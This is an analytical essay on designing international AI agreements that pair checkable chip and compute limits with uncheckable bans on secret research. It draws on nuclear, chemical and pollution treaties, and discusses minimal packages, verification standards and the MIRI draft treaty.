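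The rules differed in punishment as well as in ease of checking. A country could detain a ship with missing equipment. Detention cost the owner far more than the usual pollution fine and didn't depend on a court in the ship's home country. Mitchell's comparison can't fully separate the effect of easier detection from that of stronger punishment. The equipment also prevented violations, because keeping seawater away from the oil left captains with much less oily water to dump.

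The improvement came from requiring equipment that could be checked and that reduced discharges, which could not be checked. Putting both rules in one treaty did not make captains obey the discharge limits, but the equipment rules survived widespread cheating on those limits.

For AI, the closest equivalent may be Scher and Thiergart's proposal to connect chips in small groups with slow links between the groups, which would make large training runs on those chips impractical. But a shipbuilder, an insurer and a classification society have separate businesses to protect, whereas a government that wanted to cheat could order everyone involved in a data centre to keep the cheating secret.

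### How the cases compare

| Case | Others could check | Others could hardly check | What the drafters did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Underground tests | Dropped them | Signatories stopped testing in the air and moved underground |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Some unusual outbreaks | Laboratory work | Split them from chemical weapons and banned them without inspections | A large secret Soviet programme, and a verified chemical treaty 21 years later |
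| SALT I, 1972 | Missile launchers | Warheads on each missile | Limited launchers as a proxy | Launcher limits held while warheads multiplied |
| START I and the 1991 initiatives | Long-range missiles and bombers | Cruise missiles on ships, and tactical weapons | Made separate political promises | Inspections worked, and both sides withdrew many tactical weapons, but nobody could confirm the Russian totals |
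| Iran deal, 2015 | Centrifuges and uranium | Computer models of weapons | Put both in one text | Inspectors confirmed the early limits, while governments disputed how to check Section T |
| Oil pollution, 1970s onwards | Equipment on tankers | Discharges at sea | Put both in one treaty | Almost all large tankers installed the equipment, and many continued illegal discharges |

Separation protected the checkable commitments. The test ban's rules on the atmosphere survived decades of underground testing, chemical inspections survived the failure of the biological protocol, and START I's inspections survived doubts about tactical weapons. But separation often meant a long wait for the missing part. A comprehensive test ban treaty came 33 years after the partial one, and a treaty that checked warheads came 19 years after SALT I.

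None of the combined agreements clearly shows a party keeping an unverifiable promise because it feared losing a verifiable one. Iran may have kept Section T for that reason while the deal lasted, but nobody could tell whether it did. The oil treaty's members did not try to use the link because they had no interest in suspending the equipment rules to punish a captain for polluting.

Six cases can't establish which method is best. They were chosen to illustrate different methods, with only one or two examples of each, and a different selection could give another impression. The cases include almost no failed negotiations, so they provide little evidence about how often bundling prevents an agreement.

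Governments also did not choose at random which promises to verify. They often accept inspectors because they have already decided to comply, and they resist them most strongly when they have something valuable to hide. Any difference in compliance between verified and unverified promises may therefore partly reflect how willing governments already were to comply. Mitchell's study reduces this problem because both rules applied to the same industry at the same time, but it concerns private ships rather than rival armies.

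Records of compliance also favour promises that are hard to check, because they omit undiscovered violations. Baker reports that the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures, but there may have been failures that nobody discovered. The evidence is weakest for Section T, the cruise-missile declarations and the 1991 initiatives, where most of it comes from the texts and government statements, with no independent count of compliance.

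Political relations changed too. The test ban followed the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened both governments, and START I and the 1991 initiatives came at the end of the Cold War. The same texts might have failed ten years earlier. The United States withdrew from the Iran deal after electing a president who opposed it.

Daley raises another difficulty in applying this history to AI. Some nuclear agreements rested on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and that each could destroy the other. A lasting lead in AI might change that balance in a way that a few extra warheads wouldn't, so a secret programme like the Soviet one could matter far more.

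## When does a minimal package pass without adequate verification, and is it better than nothing?

A minimal package is the smallest set of provisions that all parties will sign. It tends to pass without adequate verification when inspections are the most disputed part of the text and the leaders want an agreement more than they want inspections. Such an agreement can still be better than none, but it can do harm if people mistake it for a strong one and stop working towards something better.

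### How a package gets thinner

Suppose Norland and Estmark start with all four clauses, and any ministry in either country can strike out what it won't accept. The drafts might go like this:

1. Inspectors may visit any site, declared or not, at two days' notice. Both armed forces object.
2. Inspectors may visit declared civilian data centres only. The AI companies object, because visitors could learn their training methods.
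3. Each state sends the other an annual declaration and agrees to "consult" about any concerns. Neither state wants to publish its chip totals first.
4. A working group will study chip declarations. The research stop and the military pledge remain, word for word, and the leaders sign.

Each change is fairly reasonable on its own, but together they leave the two states with only promises they can't check.

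Inspections are removed first because they burden a state from the first day, even if it means to comply. A state that promises to stop secret research gives up some research if it is honest and almost nothing if it isn't. If six bodies must approve the text and each has an independent 30% chance of opposing a clause, the clause survives 12% of the time. It survives 89% of the time if each has only a 2% chance of opposing it.

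The early nuclear talks had an extreme form of the same problem. According to SIPRI, the United States saw promises to disarm without adequate control as empty gestures, while the Soviet Union saw attempts to verify military activity before disarmament as amounting to espionage.

States can also have an innocent reason to leave monitoring out. Guzman (2003) points out that formal treaty status, compulsory dispute resolution and monitoring all make a violation more damaging to the violator. This encourages compliance, but some violations will still happen, and the victim doesn't necessarily gain what the violator loses. When a court orders a builder to pay a customer damages, the customer gets the money, but if a monitoring report makes other governments trust Estmark less, Norland doesn't gain that trust. Two states that each expect to commit occasional violations may therefore prefer not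 to monitor each other too closely. Treaties often leave out such mechanisms anyway. In the random sample of United Nations treaties described in *(Re)discovering the continent*, about half have no provision for resolving disputes.

Summits also put leaders under pressure to reach an agreement by a deadline, because coming home without one is a visible failure, while it may take years to find out whether a research stop has held. Before Trump and Xi met in May 2026, *AI Dialogue with China*, from the American think tank R Street Institute, warned that finance ministries might negotiate frameworks and commitments that look like summit "deliverables". The institute was worried about binding limits on American companies, but the same pressure can also produce an agreement that doesn't limit either side.

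Mediterranean governments agreed to a similar package on pollution. According to Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, they reached consensus by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping and provided no means of enforcing the minimal targets that were left, and pollution increased.

Voters may not notice what an agreement leaves out, as the loss of public pressure after the 1963 test ban suggests. An unverified promise about AI research could also reduce public pressure, but without any benefit comparable to the test ban's reduction in fallout.

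### Why high compliance can mislead

Governments often defend modest agreements by pointing out that states keep most of their treaties. Scholars including Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and Oran Young, whom Downs and colleagues call the "managerial" school, found that compliance is generally good and owes little to punishment. They concluded that most violations are problems to solve through discussion and technical help.

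Downs and colleagues accept the finding but not the conclusion, because states choose which treaties to sign. They compare this to a school board member who cuts orchestra rehearsals and finds no more mistakes than before at the next concerts, although the orchestras may have switched to easier music.

The "depth" of a treaty is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Suppose Estmark's largest planned training run is 10^27 FLOP. Estmark would comply perfectly with a limit of 10^28, but that limit would have no depth. A limit of 10^26 would force Estmark to change its plans, and so give it a reason to cheat.

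Their model of a trade deal shows why deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. Two countries start with tariffs of 100%, and each can punish cheating by raising its tariffs again for some number of periods. As the agreed cuts get larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%, although the countries are patient, with a discount factor of 0.95.

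The history of trade agreements fits the model reasonably well. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, members authorised sanctions only once. When governments agreed to much deeper trade rules in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, which authorises retaliation automatically if a country neither stops a violation nor pays compensation. Downs and colleagues don't believe states would have accepted the deeper rules without the stronger enforcement.

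The managerial school has some good replies. Treaties are often ambiguous, governments sometimes lack the capacity to comply, and retaliation over a minor breach can escalate. If 4,000 chips are missing from an Estmark data centre because of a clerical error, it is better to call Estmark than to start a trade war. Chayes and Chayes also argue that transparency can deter cheating without sanctions, because a state that expects to be caught has less to gain from cheating. Downs and colleagues think this deterrent effect depends on how others react to the discovery.

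Arms control also gives the managerial school some support. Downs and colleagues concede that the INF Treaty, START I and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe made large cuts without enforcement provisions. But the Soviet Union was changing so quickly that its earlier plans are a poor guide to what it would have done without the treaties.

Compliance can also make an agreement look worse than it is. Suppose Estmark promises to cut its large training runs from 20 a year to 5 but carries out 8. It has broken its promise, but it still makes 12 fewer runs. Norland, by contrast, promises to run no more than 20 a year, which it was planning anyway, so it complies fully without changing anything. *How compliance understates effectiveness* gives a real example of such an undemanding baseline. Russia measured its emissions under the Kyoto Protocol against 1990, before the Soviet economy collapsed,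 so it had already made huge reductions.

Another objection is that an agreement can be deep in several ways, including how specific its obligations are, how it monitors and enforces them, and how it settles disputes. For this reason, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, call it too simple to assume, as many scholars do, that deeper agreements attract fewer countries. Norland therefore shouldn't assume that dropping the inspectors will bring in more countries, since they may be staying out because of the chip limit.

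Few current AI agreements have been demanding enough to test any of this. If the United States and China keep a promise about human control that both meant to follow anyway, that will be little evidence of whether they would keep a promise to slow down.

### Trading legal force for inspections

Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, argues that negotiators trade off three features of an agreement: whether it is legally binding, how much it requires, and how closely anyone monitors it. A government that insists on a binding treaty may have to accept easier obligations or weaker monitoring.

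The treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin signed in May 2002 shows how a minimal package can pass without adequate verification. It was legally binding and limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads by the end of 2012. It had no inspections of its own, yet the US Senate approved it unanimously.

The lack of inspections mattered less because both presidents had already announced large cuts, so neither had much reason to cheat, and because START I inspections continued until 2009. New START, which had its own inspections, followed in 2010. Norland and Estmark would have no earlier chip treaty whose inspections they could rely on.

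Agreements can also influence behavior without being legally binding. The Basel Accord of 1988 set standards for how much capital banks should hold. The committee behind it says its conclusions were never intended to have legal force, but regulators in many countries adopted the standards. In AI, Anthropic has voluntarily given METR's evaluators access, and they can check more than either government can under the US–China understandings. A non-binding arrangement with inspectors may therefore be worth more than a treaty without them.

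One difficulty with Raustiala's account is that scholars haven't reached a consensus on why states choose non-binding agreements, as Guzman and Meyer report in *International Soft Law*. This makes it hard to predict what a government would offer in exchange for dropping legal force. Guzman and Meyer also report no consensus on whether "soft law", a loose term for rules with little or no legal force, is a coherent category, but Raustiala avoids that problem by treating every agreement as either binding or not.

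States don't always have to trade binding force, demanding terms and inspection against one another. The Chemical Weapons Convention is binding, demanding and closely inspected. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI has no published text or inspections, and apparently requires little of either side. How much the parties want an agreement probably matters more than how they balance these features, although they do face a trade-off for any given level of interest.

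Raustiala also notes that powerful states can shape agreements to suit themselves, so weaker states often face the deeper obligations. The United States and China might agree on rules that barely affect their own laboratories but require substantial changes from countries that host data centres or trade in chips.

### How a rising standard can block every deal

People who oppose an agreement can also demand so much verification that no agreement passes. In *The politics of verification*, Gallagher (1999) traces this problem through nuclear test ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton and finds that the dominant American assumptions about verification made stable agreements harder to reach. American officials have often called verification "the critical element of arms control", which makes it an obvious thing to attack for people who dislike a treaty for other reasons.

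One of Daley's warnings for AI from this history is that opponents can exploit genuine technical uncertainty. His example is "cavity decoupling", in which a state muffles the tremor from a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but an evader would have needed suitable rock, a huge excavation and a way to contain the explosion without leaving other evidence. Opponents of a test ban assumed this would be easy and treated any chance of evasion as disqualifying. Supporters stressed the difficulties and the consequences of getting caught.

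According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Arms Control*, opponents in the US government and Congress seized on new technical findings as conclusive proof that nobody could verify a complete test ban. The Soviet delegation dismissed the findings as an attempt to prevent agreement. The Eisenhower administration paid for research on better monitoring and tried to avoid the dispute by proposing to ban only the tests that the planned control system could verify.

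An article with the same title as Gallagher's book, *The politics of verification* (1993), makes a harsher accusation about later talks on limiting underground tests. It argues that opponents delayed progress towards a complete ban by misrepresenting the uncertainties in American monitoring as a fatal flaw. In its view, the main obstacle was that several administrations were unwilling to accept further limits, rather than the technology. It also credits the talks with producing new verification procedures.

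Changes to the standard that sound modest can require much more access. In the earlier training-run example, about 300 random checks gave a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment if 1% of the segments were false. If Norland's legislature asked for a 99% chance, inspectors would need about 460 checks. If it also wanted them to catch a run in which only 0.1% of the segments were false, they would need about 4,600, more than 15 times the original number.

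### Daley's feedback loop

Such demands are especially awkward for AI because of what Daley describes as a feedback loop. In the Norland–Estmark case, it would work like this:

1. Estmark fears that inspections will reveal its secrets, so it restricts the data it provides.
2. With less data, Norland is less certain that Estmark is complying.
3. Norland's legislators, soldiers or officials cite that doubt and demand a higher standard of verification.
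4. Inspectors can meet the higher standard only with more access, which makes Estmark more worried about spying.

Better technology doesn't necessarily stop the loop. Software that detects banned training runs may also be good at inferring other things from the same records. Norland might use monthly totals of chip use to infer how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of breakdowns to infer how reliable Estmark's computing is. Norland could also store the data and analyse it years later with better AI, so Estmark has to consider what future systems could learn from it, as well as today's. Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can make agreement harder.

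Daley's main proposal is "filterability". Inspectors should receive only the answer to the compliance question, and the inspected state should be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. The mutually verified data centre described earlier has a similar purpose. Daley admits that filterability may not work against a determined government. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leaks in six limited verification tasks, but a whole treaty would involve much more, and no filter can limit what spies learn elsewhere.

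Daley also wants independent teams to test proposed ways of cheating before governments commit to fixed positions. The teams would agree in advance on what a cheater could do, disclose their funding and publish uncertainty ranges. A trusted panel would handle results that could help a cheater. The Group of Scientific Experts, which tested monitoring methods later used in the 1996 test ban treaty, shows that technical cooperation can come before political agreement. That process took two decades, though, and Daley doesn't think an AI agreement can wait that long.

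These measures would slow the loop but not end it. They would also help distinguish serious objections from what Daley calls "killer amendments", demands meant to make agreement impossible. One test is whether the objector will say in advance what evidence would be good enough. A legislator who asks for a 90% chance of detecting a 10,000-chip run, and would vote for a system that achieves it, is setting a standard. If he then asks for 99% and 1,000 chips, he may be trying to block the treaty, or he may have learned that smaller runs are dangerous. The second explanation is more plausible for AI than it usually was for missiles, because rapid progress in algorithms can make smaller runs dangerous.

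A rising standard for verification can also produce a minimal package by accident. Legislators may reject a chip clause because inspectors could miss 5% of the chips, yet accept a research promise without applying any such test, because nobody claims it can be checked. This is most likely if the promise appears in a summit statement, since the American requirement for a verification assessment applies to treaties that go to the Senate.

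### Should the parties sign now or wait?

Whether to sign a minimal deal depends partly on whether signing makes a strong one more or less likely. Suppose no deal is worth 0, a minimal deal is worth 1 and a strong deal is worth 10. If the parties refuse the minimal deal and wait, they have a 30% chance of a strong deal and a 70% chance of no deal, so waiting is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3.

If they sign now, let s be the probability that a strong deal later replaces the minimal one. Signing is worth

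10s + 1(1 − s) = 1 + 9s

This is at least 3 when s is at least 2/9, or about 22%. The parties can therefore accept a drop of up to about 8 percentage points in their chance of a strong deal.

Now suppose the minimal deal creates false assurance and is worth −1, because Norland believes the research has stopped and cuts its spending on intelligence and emergency planning. Signing is then worth 11s − 1, so it makes sense only if s is at least 4/11, or about 36%. That means signing has to raise the chance of a strong deal by more than 6 percentage points.

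| Chance of a strong deal if the parties wait | Chance needed after signing if the minimal deal is worth 1 | Chance needed if it is worth −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Any chance will do | 18% |
| 30% | 22% | 36% |
| 60% | 56% | 64% |

A minimal deal with an expected value of 0 is worth signing only if signing it doesn't reduce the chance of a strong one. The expected value would be 0 for Norland if it thought the deal was equally likely to be worth 1 or −1.

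The answer also depends on whether the minimal deal will still be available later. If the parties can still sign it, for a value of 1, after failing to get a strong deal, then waiting is worth 3.7. Signing early then makes sense only if s is at least 30%, meaning that it doesn't reduce the chance of a strong deal. The minimal deal is more attractive if this really is the last chance to sign, but negotiators have an incentive to describe every chance as the last.

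If a strong deal would take a long time to reach, signing a minimal one now can be better. Suppose the strong deal would come so late that it was worth only 5. Waiting would then be worth 1.5, and a minimal deal worth 1 would need only a 12.5% chance of leading to a strong one to match that. This matters for AI because models may become much more dangerous during a long negotiation.

### Where the probabilities could come from

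No data set gives these probabilities for AI. The gaps between weak and strong agreements in the earlier cases are a rough guide to how long a stronger agreement takes. The full test ban came 33 years after the partial one, and New START came 8 years after the 2002 treaty. If a strong AI agreement would be useful only within five years, none of these examples is encouraging.

But they can't show what waiting would have achieved. Without the partial test ban, the superpowers might have agreed on a full ban sooner, or they might have kept testing in the air for another decade. Baker's observation that the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones has a similar limitation, because it covers only the systems that became strong. To estimate how often weak systems become strong, researchers would also have to count the ones that stayed weak.

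Some evidence could come from an AI agreement itself. A stronger agreement has probably become more likely if governments increase spending on verification after signing, appoint inspectors and test equipment together, and less likely if they cut the budget and treat the matter as settled. Daley's joint tests would also provide evidence, because a strong deal has little chance if nobody can build a monitoring system that both states will accept.

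Researchers could measure false assurance with a survey that shows people two versions of an agreement, one with inspectors and one without, and asks how much danger remains and whether governments should do more. If the answers were nearly the same, people would be getting most of their reassurance from the signature. Legislators' views may matter more than the public's because legislators approve the budgets.

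To judge depth, researchers would need to know what companies and armed forces were planning before the talks. Orders for chips and electricity could reveal plans for large data centres, but they would reveal much less about research on algorithms. Depth is therefore hardest to estimate for the promises that are hardest to check.

### What should governments sign now?

The R Street Institute wants the United States to talk to China without signing an agreement. It fears that China could openly leave an agreement after the United States had adapted to its limits, or stay in and cheat. For open departure, it cites Japan, which withdrew in 1934 from the naval limits of the 1920s and began building freely after the other navies had spent years designing their fleets around those limits. For hidden cheating, it cites the Soviet biological weapons programme. R Street would use the talks to discuss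 shared concerns, agree on voluntary norms and set up crisis channels.

Even a measurable limit needs verification, as the naval case shows. Downs and colleagues report that governments exceeded the tonnage limits while the treaty was in force. The American aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* weighed nearly 36,000 tons each instead of the permitted 33,000, and the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations. R Street says that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, which negotiators could limit directly. But chips are a rough equivalent, though counting them wouldn't reveal secret research.

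The convention in R Street's biological example had no inspectors, so the example is a better argument against unverified promises than against treaties in general. R Street prefers voluntary norms, but a country that kept such a norm while its rival secretly ignored it would also be at a disadvantage, although it could abandon the norm more easily than a treaty.

MacCarthy and Schonander propose regular exchanges between experts, which would make the talks more organised than R Street suggests, but they would avoid even shared norms for now. Red lines and limits on releasing models might come later, after confidence-building had restored some trust. Triolo suggests that the two governments define red lines on cyberattacks, biosecurity and other dangers, but MacCarthy and Schonander consider this too ambitious for the next phase.

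Since nobody signs a promise, the public is less likely to be falsely reassured. Regular contact between technical staff could also raise the chance of a stronger agreement. But MacCarthy and Schonander don't say how the two governments would know when they trusted each other enough to go further, and the exchanges could continue indefinitely while the companies raced.

Daley would keep the monitoring and drop the limits on capability. The United States and China would declare large training runs in advance, and inspectors would check for undeclared ones. He calls this "reciprocal warning". Both sides could continue to build more capable models, but neither could surprise the other as easily. This is a minimal package with verification, the reverse of Norland and Estmark's fourth draft.

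The leading country still has to agree to give warning, and it has little reason to tell its rival what it is training if it believes it can win a lasting advantage. Inspectors who discover a training run after the company has trained and copied the model provide information too late for it to serve as a warning. As Daley acknowledges, a state could also gain new capabilities without a new training run by letting an existing model reason for longer.

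Plan A, a detailed scenario for an international slowdown, is the most ambitious of the four. One of its authors argues that what happens during a slowdown matters more than how long it lasts. A good slowdown would give researchers time to use capable AI systems for safety work and let companies choose safer methods even if they were less efficient. A slowdown that came too early or was badly run could do net harm by using up the political will for a better one, wasting a lead over less careful developers, or leaving the world with a much larger stock of chips when racing resumed.

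He still thinks a crude slowdown is probably better than none. He puts the chance of a "great future" at 95% with a well-run ten-year slowdown, 50% with a crude one and 20% with none, though these are personal judgements. On his figures, if the crude version could never improve, waiting for the well-run one would be better only if its probability, p, were above 40% (20 + 75p > 50). But even his crude slowdown includes harsh, enforced limits on computing. A summit statement without inspectors would offer much less protection, so his figures don't show that any agreement is better than none.

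Plan A also includes estimates of serious risks after signature. One author estimates a roughly 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or degrade significantly within ten years, or nearly 7% a year if the risk were constant. Another's median estimate is that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power. That would be 5,000 of every million chips, and 5,000 H100s could reach the draft treaty's 10^24 FLOP limit in about six days.

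The author who compares the scenarios estimates a risk of around 20% that a secret project overtakes the deal or comes close enough to force the other parties to respond. He therefore considers open breakdown the bigger danger, though he expects its consequences to be slightly less bad. But his estimate assumes Plan A's extensive monitoring. If the parties only promise to stop secret research, the risk from hidden projects could be considerably higher.

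## How can a text link the two kinds of commitment without weakening either?

Treaty drafters can decide what happens to the chip inspections when someone suspects secret research, even though they can't make that research visible. They have several tools for this, but most create a new problem in solving the original one.

### Keeping one failure from spreading

Norland and Estmark could put the research promise in a separate document, so that a dispute over it doesn't affect the chip treaty. Scher and colleagues note that nuclear agreements developed this way, with separate texts for the IAEA, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and START, and they expect a real AI deal to need several texts too.

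The drawback is that Estmark could sign the document it likes and ignore the other. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided this in 1972 through Article VIII of the SALT I Interim Agreement, which brought the agreement into force at the same time as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The two were independent after that, and the agreement expired in 1977 while the treaty lasted until 2002.

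A severability clause gives similar protection within a single text by keeping some articles in force if others fail. Under Article 44 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that withdraws from a treaty without such a clause must normally leave the whole treaty. A treaty can also set its own rule on serious breaches, which overrides the convention's rule in Article 60. Norland and Estmark could therefore agree that a breach of the research clause never justifies expelling chip inspectors.

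Estmark would then know that it can't lose the chip deal over secret research, so linkage would no longer deter it. One compromise is to bar the parties from suspending inspections over a suspected breach but let them do so over a proven one.

### Making one clause wait for another

A treaty can delay a limit until the parties can check it. Article IV of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires the verification system to be ready when the treaty enters into force. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits underground tests to 150 kilotons, has no such clause, but it also entered into force only after the United States and the Soviet Union had negotiated stronger verification. They signed it in 1974, and it entered into force in December 1990.

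A state that dislikes the limit can exploit such a condition by repeatedly finding faults in the equipment. The text should therefore set a pass mark and a date for the test, and name someone other than the two governments to run it.

An if-then commitment is a promise to do something if a defined event happens. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 had one in Article 21. If a country not bound by the limits built ships that threatened a member's security, the member could exceed its own limit, and the others could then build in proportion. But each member decided for itself whether it was threatened, so a government that wanted more ships could claim a threat.

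An if-then commitment works much better when both sides can check its trigger. "If inspectors can't account for 98% of a hall's computing, the hall shuts down" is usable. But under "If Estmark resumes secret research, Norland may buy more chips", the two sides would just argue about whether Estmark had resumed it.

Proxy commitments such as computing limits need revision because better algorithms let developers do more with the same amount of computing. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is a good model. Article 6 requires the treaty's members to reassess their limits at least every four years. If they can't reach consensus, Article 2 lets a qualified majority adjust the limits for everyone, including members who voted against the change.

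With only two parties, majority voting is useless, so the default matters more. If both must agree to lower the computing limit, whichever state has the better algorithms can block the change. If the limit instead halves every year unless both agree to keep it, neither state can block the cut alone. But an automatic cut could go too far, or take the limit below what inspectors can detect.

### Responding to doubt

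Graduated responses let a state act on a suspicion without ending the treaty. Norland might ask for an explanation, then request records, inspect a site, cut chip sales, and only then suspend the agreement. Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out similar steps, from restricting a member's rights to bringing a grave case before the United Nations.

A party that is cheating can use the lower steps to gain time. If each of five steps takes 30 days, a secret project that needs six months will be nearly finished by the time Norland reaches the top step. The agreement should set short deadlines for each step and let Norland skip steps in an emergency.

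Challenge inspections are short-notice visits to a suspect site. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes against it within 12 hours. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty instead requires at least 30 of its council's 51 members to vote in favour.

The chemical rule looks stronger, but no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. A government that asks for one may provoke a request in return, and it will be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing. For secret AI research, the result could also be misleading, because inspectors can clear one building while the team works in another.

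Whistleblower protection helps when inspectors don't know which building to visit. Article X of the draft by Scher and colleagues cancels any confidentiality agreement that would stop a person from reporting a violation, protects relatives, and requires members to offer asylum. Scher and colleagues borrow partly from the Cold War, when a 1949 American law let in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families.

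These protections are most useful to someone who has already left the country. A researcher in an Estmark military laboratory might reasonably doubt that a treaty would keep her out of prison. Cash rewards could encourage more people to come forward, but they would also attract false reports, and governments may see the rewards as payment for betrayal.

### Dates and labels

A sunset clause ends a treaty on a fixed date, and a review clause requires the parties to reconsider it at intervals. New START had a ten-year term under Article XIV, with one possible extension of up to five years. Article X of the NPT required members to decide after 25 years how long to continue the treaty, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* describes a joint project to build human-level AI, modelled on Intelsat, the international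 satellite organisation. The project's design avoids locking in major decisions where possible.

A fixed end date makes a treaty on a fast-changing technology easier to sign. But as that date approaches, each side has less future cooperation to lose by cheating. Negotiators can reduce this problem by deciding whether to renew the treaty two or three years before it expires.

A schedule of assurance would state how likely inspectors are to catch a violation of each clause. Harack and colleagues provide a starting point by separating rules that existing hardware can verify from those that need investment or face political barriers. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules with different inspection rules, though it sorts them by danger and commercial use rather than by how likely inspectors are to catch a violation.

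Such a schedule would address false credibility, because nobody could cite accurate chip counts as evidence that research had stopped. It would also show potential violators where cheating is hardest to detect and give the treaty's opponents material to quote against it. The parties could limit these risks by publishing broad grades and keeping the detection rates secret.

### The fullest AI example

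The draft that Scher and colleagues published for MIRI in November 2025 uses most of these tools. Besides the ban above 10^24 FLOP and the monitoring above 10^22, it forbids more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) and the conference version that Scher and colleagues published in 2026 keep these thresholds. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's blog lists no revised draft as of its latest post, on 9 September 2026.

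The draft creates a technical body to run the monitoring, under an executive council initially made up of the United States and China. The table shows how they would check each part and what would happen if they couldn't.

| Part | How others would check it | If the check isn't good enough |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs (Article IV) | Developers report their code and give supervised access to data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve | The run can't start |
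| Chips (Articles V and VI) | States register every cluster above 16 H100s within 120 days, update the register every 90 days and let monitors follow new chips from the factory | Factories that nobody can monitor stop making AI chips |
| Use of chips (Article VII) | Inspectors, cameras, power readings and repeated computations | Operators switch the chips off |
| Research (Articles VIII and IX) | Interviews, records of where researchers work, and auditors inside selected organisations | Nothing happens automatically |

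A company that can't satisfy inspectors about its hardware loses the use of its chips, so it has a reason to make verification work. Doubt about its research leads only to a dispute, because there is no comparable way to stop people from doing research.

Scher and colleagues are hopeful about checking research partly because few people can do it. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical. Interviewers could plausibly keep track of several hundred people. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and a secret team could recruit from them. Scher and colleagues concede that a small project on a different approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

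The proposal's best link between the two kinds of commitment is a list of approved techniques. Any training run above 10^22 FLOP may use only methods on the list, and inspectors check the code before the run starts. Like the earlier ban on particular methods, the list restricts the use of methods rather than research into them. But it also excludes methods known only to a secret team, because any method not on the list is prohibited in these runs.

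The list has gaps for work below the threshold and on hidden chips. By the paper's calculation, 16 H100s working efficiently would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, so a small team could test many ideas without approval.

### What happens if one part of the draft fails?

If algorithms improve despite the research ban, the technical body can test new models and propose lower thresholds. In an emergency, its director-general can lower them immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Either the United States or China could therefore restore the old thresholds by withholding its vote.

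Lowering thresholds can compensate for only a limited amount of secret progress. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the 16-chip limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall below two chips after two years to stay equally strict. But Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be hard to find.

The draft's weakest point is the council's voting rule. A challenge inspection needs consensus, so China and the United States could each veto visits to their own country's laboratories. The same rule appears to apply when the council decides whether anyone has broken the agreement. The draft could work well when both founders suspect a third country, but much less well when they suspect each other.

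Each founder would have to rely on its own intelligence agencies, which receive everything the technical body collects. If the council is deadlocked, Article XII lets a state with credible evidence act alone. That state would normally start with sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council, and could attack the facilities as a last resort. Some intermediate responses are therefore missing. The United States could impose sanctions on China over a suspected laboratory, or even bomb the laboratory, but could not make China open it to inspection.

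*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, instead has a 15-member council approve challenge inspections by majority vote. The council includes the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Under this rule, a suspected country could not veto an inspection, but Washington and Beijing would be much less likely to sign. Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that the agreement can change quickly.

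The draft by Scher and colleagues has no severability clause, so a state that wants to escape the research ban has to leave the whole agreement. It must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its larger chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. A state that still intends to build superintelligence is unlikely to cooperate. Scher and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they note that sanctions didn't stop North Korea after it left the NPT. They mention stronger options, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips. Those would make withdrawal less dangerous, but either government could also use its switch in an unrelated dispute.

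### The order of the stages

Scher and colleagues describe a possible route to the agreement in six stages, which they call hypothetical rather than recommended:

1. The United States and China make a joint declaration, which includes a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Each starts tracking chips at home and funds research on verification.
2. They open secure channels between officials, exchange confidential annual reports on powerful systems, and give notice of large training runs.
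3. They negotiate limits and test the monitoring.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers use the time to work on making superintelligence safe, while governments prepare for its effects on jobs and power.
6. The world puts the solutions into practice.

The promise that nobody can check comes first, when little else depends on it, and the binding limits wait until somebody has tested the monitors. This order seems sensible. However, the chip limits and the research bans start together in the fourth stage, even though the chip limits might be ready years earlier. The stated reason is that if the agreement restricted only chips or only research, capability would keep rising through the other.

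### Objections and replies

Many people will object to any ban on research. Scher and colleagues say they dislike it too, but argue that chip limits can't hold without it. They add that progress can come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of normal progress. This is a good argument for the ban, but it doesn't make the ban easier to verify. The talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* suggests asking of any proposed treaty whether it prevents the danger and whether other countries can verify it. The treaty articles that ban research do much better on the first question than on the second.

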